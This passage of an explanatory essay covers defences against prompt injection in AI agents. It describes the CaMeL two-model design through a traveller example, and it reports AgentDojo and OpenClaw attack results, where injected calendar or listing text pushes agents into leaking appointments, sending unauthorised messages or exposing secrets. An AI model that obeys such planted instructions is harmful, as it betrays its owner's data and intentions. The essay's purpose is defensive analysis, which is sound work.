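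A platform can do much of this work for all its customers at once, as Composio tried to do after its breach. To do so, the platform needs a list of every token it holds and a tested way to cancel each one. Composio's trouble with fixed API keys suggests that a platform that accepts them cannot promise a complete shutdown. The October thefts showed that the platform must also act quickly.

### Separating the owner's request from other text

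The measures so far limit what a hijacked agent can do. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) presents CaMeL, a design that tries to stop outside text from hijacking the agent. It divides the work between two models so that the one that plans the actions never receives that text.

Suppose the traveller asks the agent to send a client the address of Thursday's meeting:

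1. The planning model reads only her request. It writes a short program that finds the event, extracts the address, looks up the client in her contacts and sends the message.
2. Ordinary software runs the program. It labels each piece of data with its source and with who may see it.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the event and picks out the address.
4. Before sending the message, the software checks the labels against a set of rules. If the recipient came from the event's text and not from her contacts, it can refuse or ask her.

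An instruction in the event to hand over all her appointments cannot add a step to the program, even if it completely fools the second model. The event text can still supply a false address for the meeting. A biased hotel listing would also still work as an attack, because the second model has to read it. The design does not protect against the use of a stolen token.

An agent using CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks with the defence's security guarantee in place, compared with 84% for an agent without a defence. Ma and colleagues' later comparison of defences also found that defended agents completed fewer tasks.

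The design makes some requests harder to handle. If the traveller forwards a conference email and writes "sort out what I need", the planning model cannot read the email to find out what she needs. Someone also has to write the rules, and strict rules produce more requests for approval. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, tracking where information came from after a model has mixed several sources is an open research problem.

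### Better models or limits outside them

Developers disagree about how far they can rely on the model to resist malicious instructions. When OpenAI launched its Atlas browser in October 2025, its security chief, Dane Stuckey, wrote that people should eventually be able to trust its agent as they would a competent, security-aware colleague. He also called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem". OpenAI had trained the model to ignore malicious instructions and added other safeguards.

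Willison replied that in security 99% is a failing grade. His point holds when an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. At the same rate, an attacker who sends the same text to 10,000 people's agents would hijack about 100 of them. *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), a security researcher's commentary, goes further and calls this kind of training "mostly wasted effort".

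Newer models resist AgentDojo's standard attacks far better than 2024 models did, and Pirch and colleagues found a similar effect when they repeated their tests with other models. On OpenClaw, all 16 attacks worked with Qwen3.5 but only five with GPT-5.5. The researchers did not rewrite the failed attacks to suit GPT-5.5, so a determined attacker would probably have done better, but many attackers would not make that effort.

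In the same tests, model training was a less reliable defence than IronClaw's software restrictions. The five attacks that the software blocked failed with every model tested. Of the seven it did not block, six still worked with GPT-5.5, including the unauthorised message. In the seventh, GPT-5.5 looked up the other person's secret as asked, then blacked it out in its reply. The software allowed the model to read the secret, so whether it leaked depended on the model's judgement.

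*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* makes the fullest case for outside limits, arguing that developers should treat the model as untrusted and have separate software check every action. It predicts that persistent attackers will always get past defences that rely on the model, though it accepts that a more robust model leaves less for the other defences to do. It also acknowledges that permissions are harder to define for an agent than for a phone app. An app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can list the permissions it needs in advance. An agent's task changes with each request, and nobody yet has a reliable way to turn "move my flight and tell the team" into exact rules.

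OpenAI uses both safety training, which it describes as one of several layers, and fixed limits, which it groups under Lockdown Mode. OpenAI and its critics disagree mostly about the default settings. OpenAI leaves Lockdown Mode off by default and relies more on the model, because the limits would remove much of what people want from an agent. Its critics would prefer a less capable agent by default.

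How well software rules can limit a compromise may depend on the action. Software can prevent an agent from opening a password vault after it reads a stranger's invitation, and few owners would miss that ability. But if a traveller has allowed the agent to book either a hotel in London or one in Paris, software cannot determine which she wanted, so she has to rely on the model's judgement or her own.
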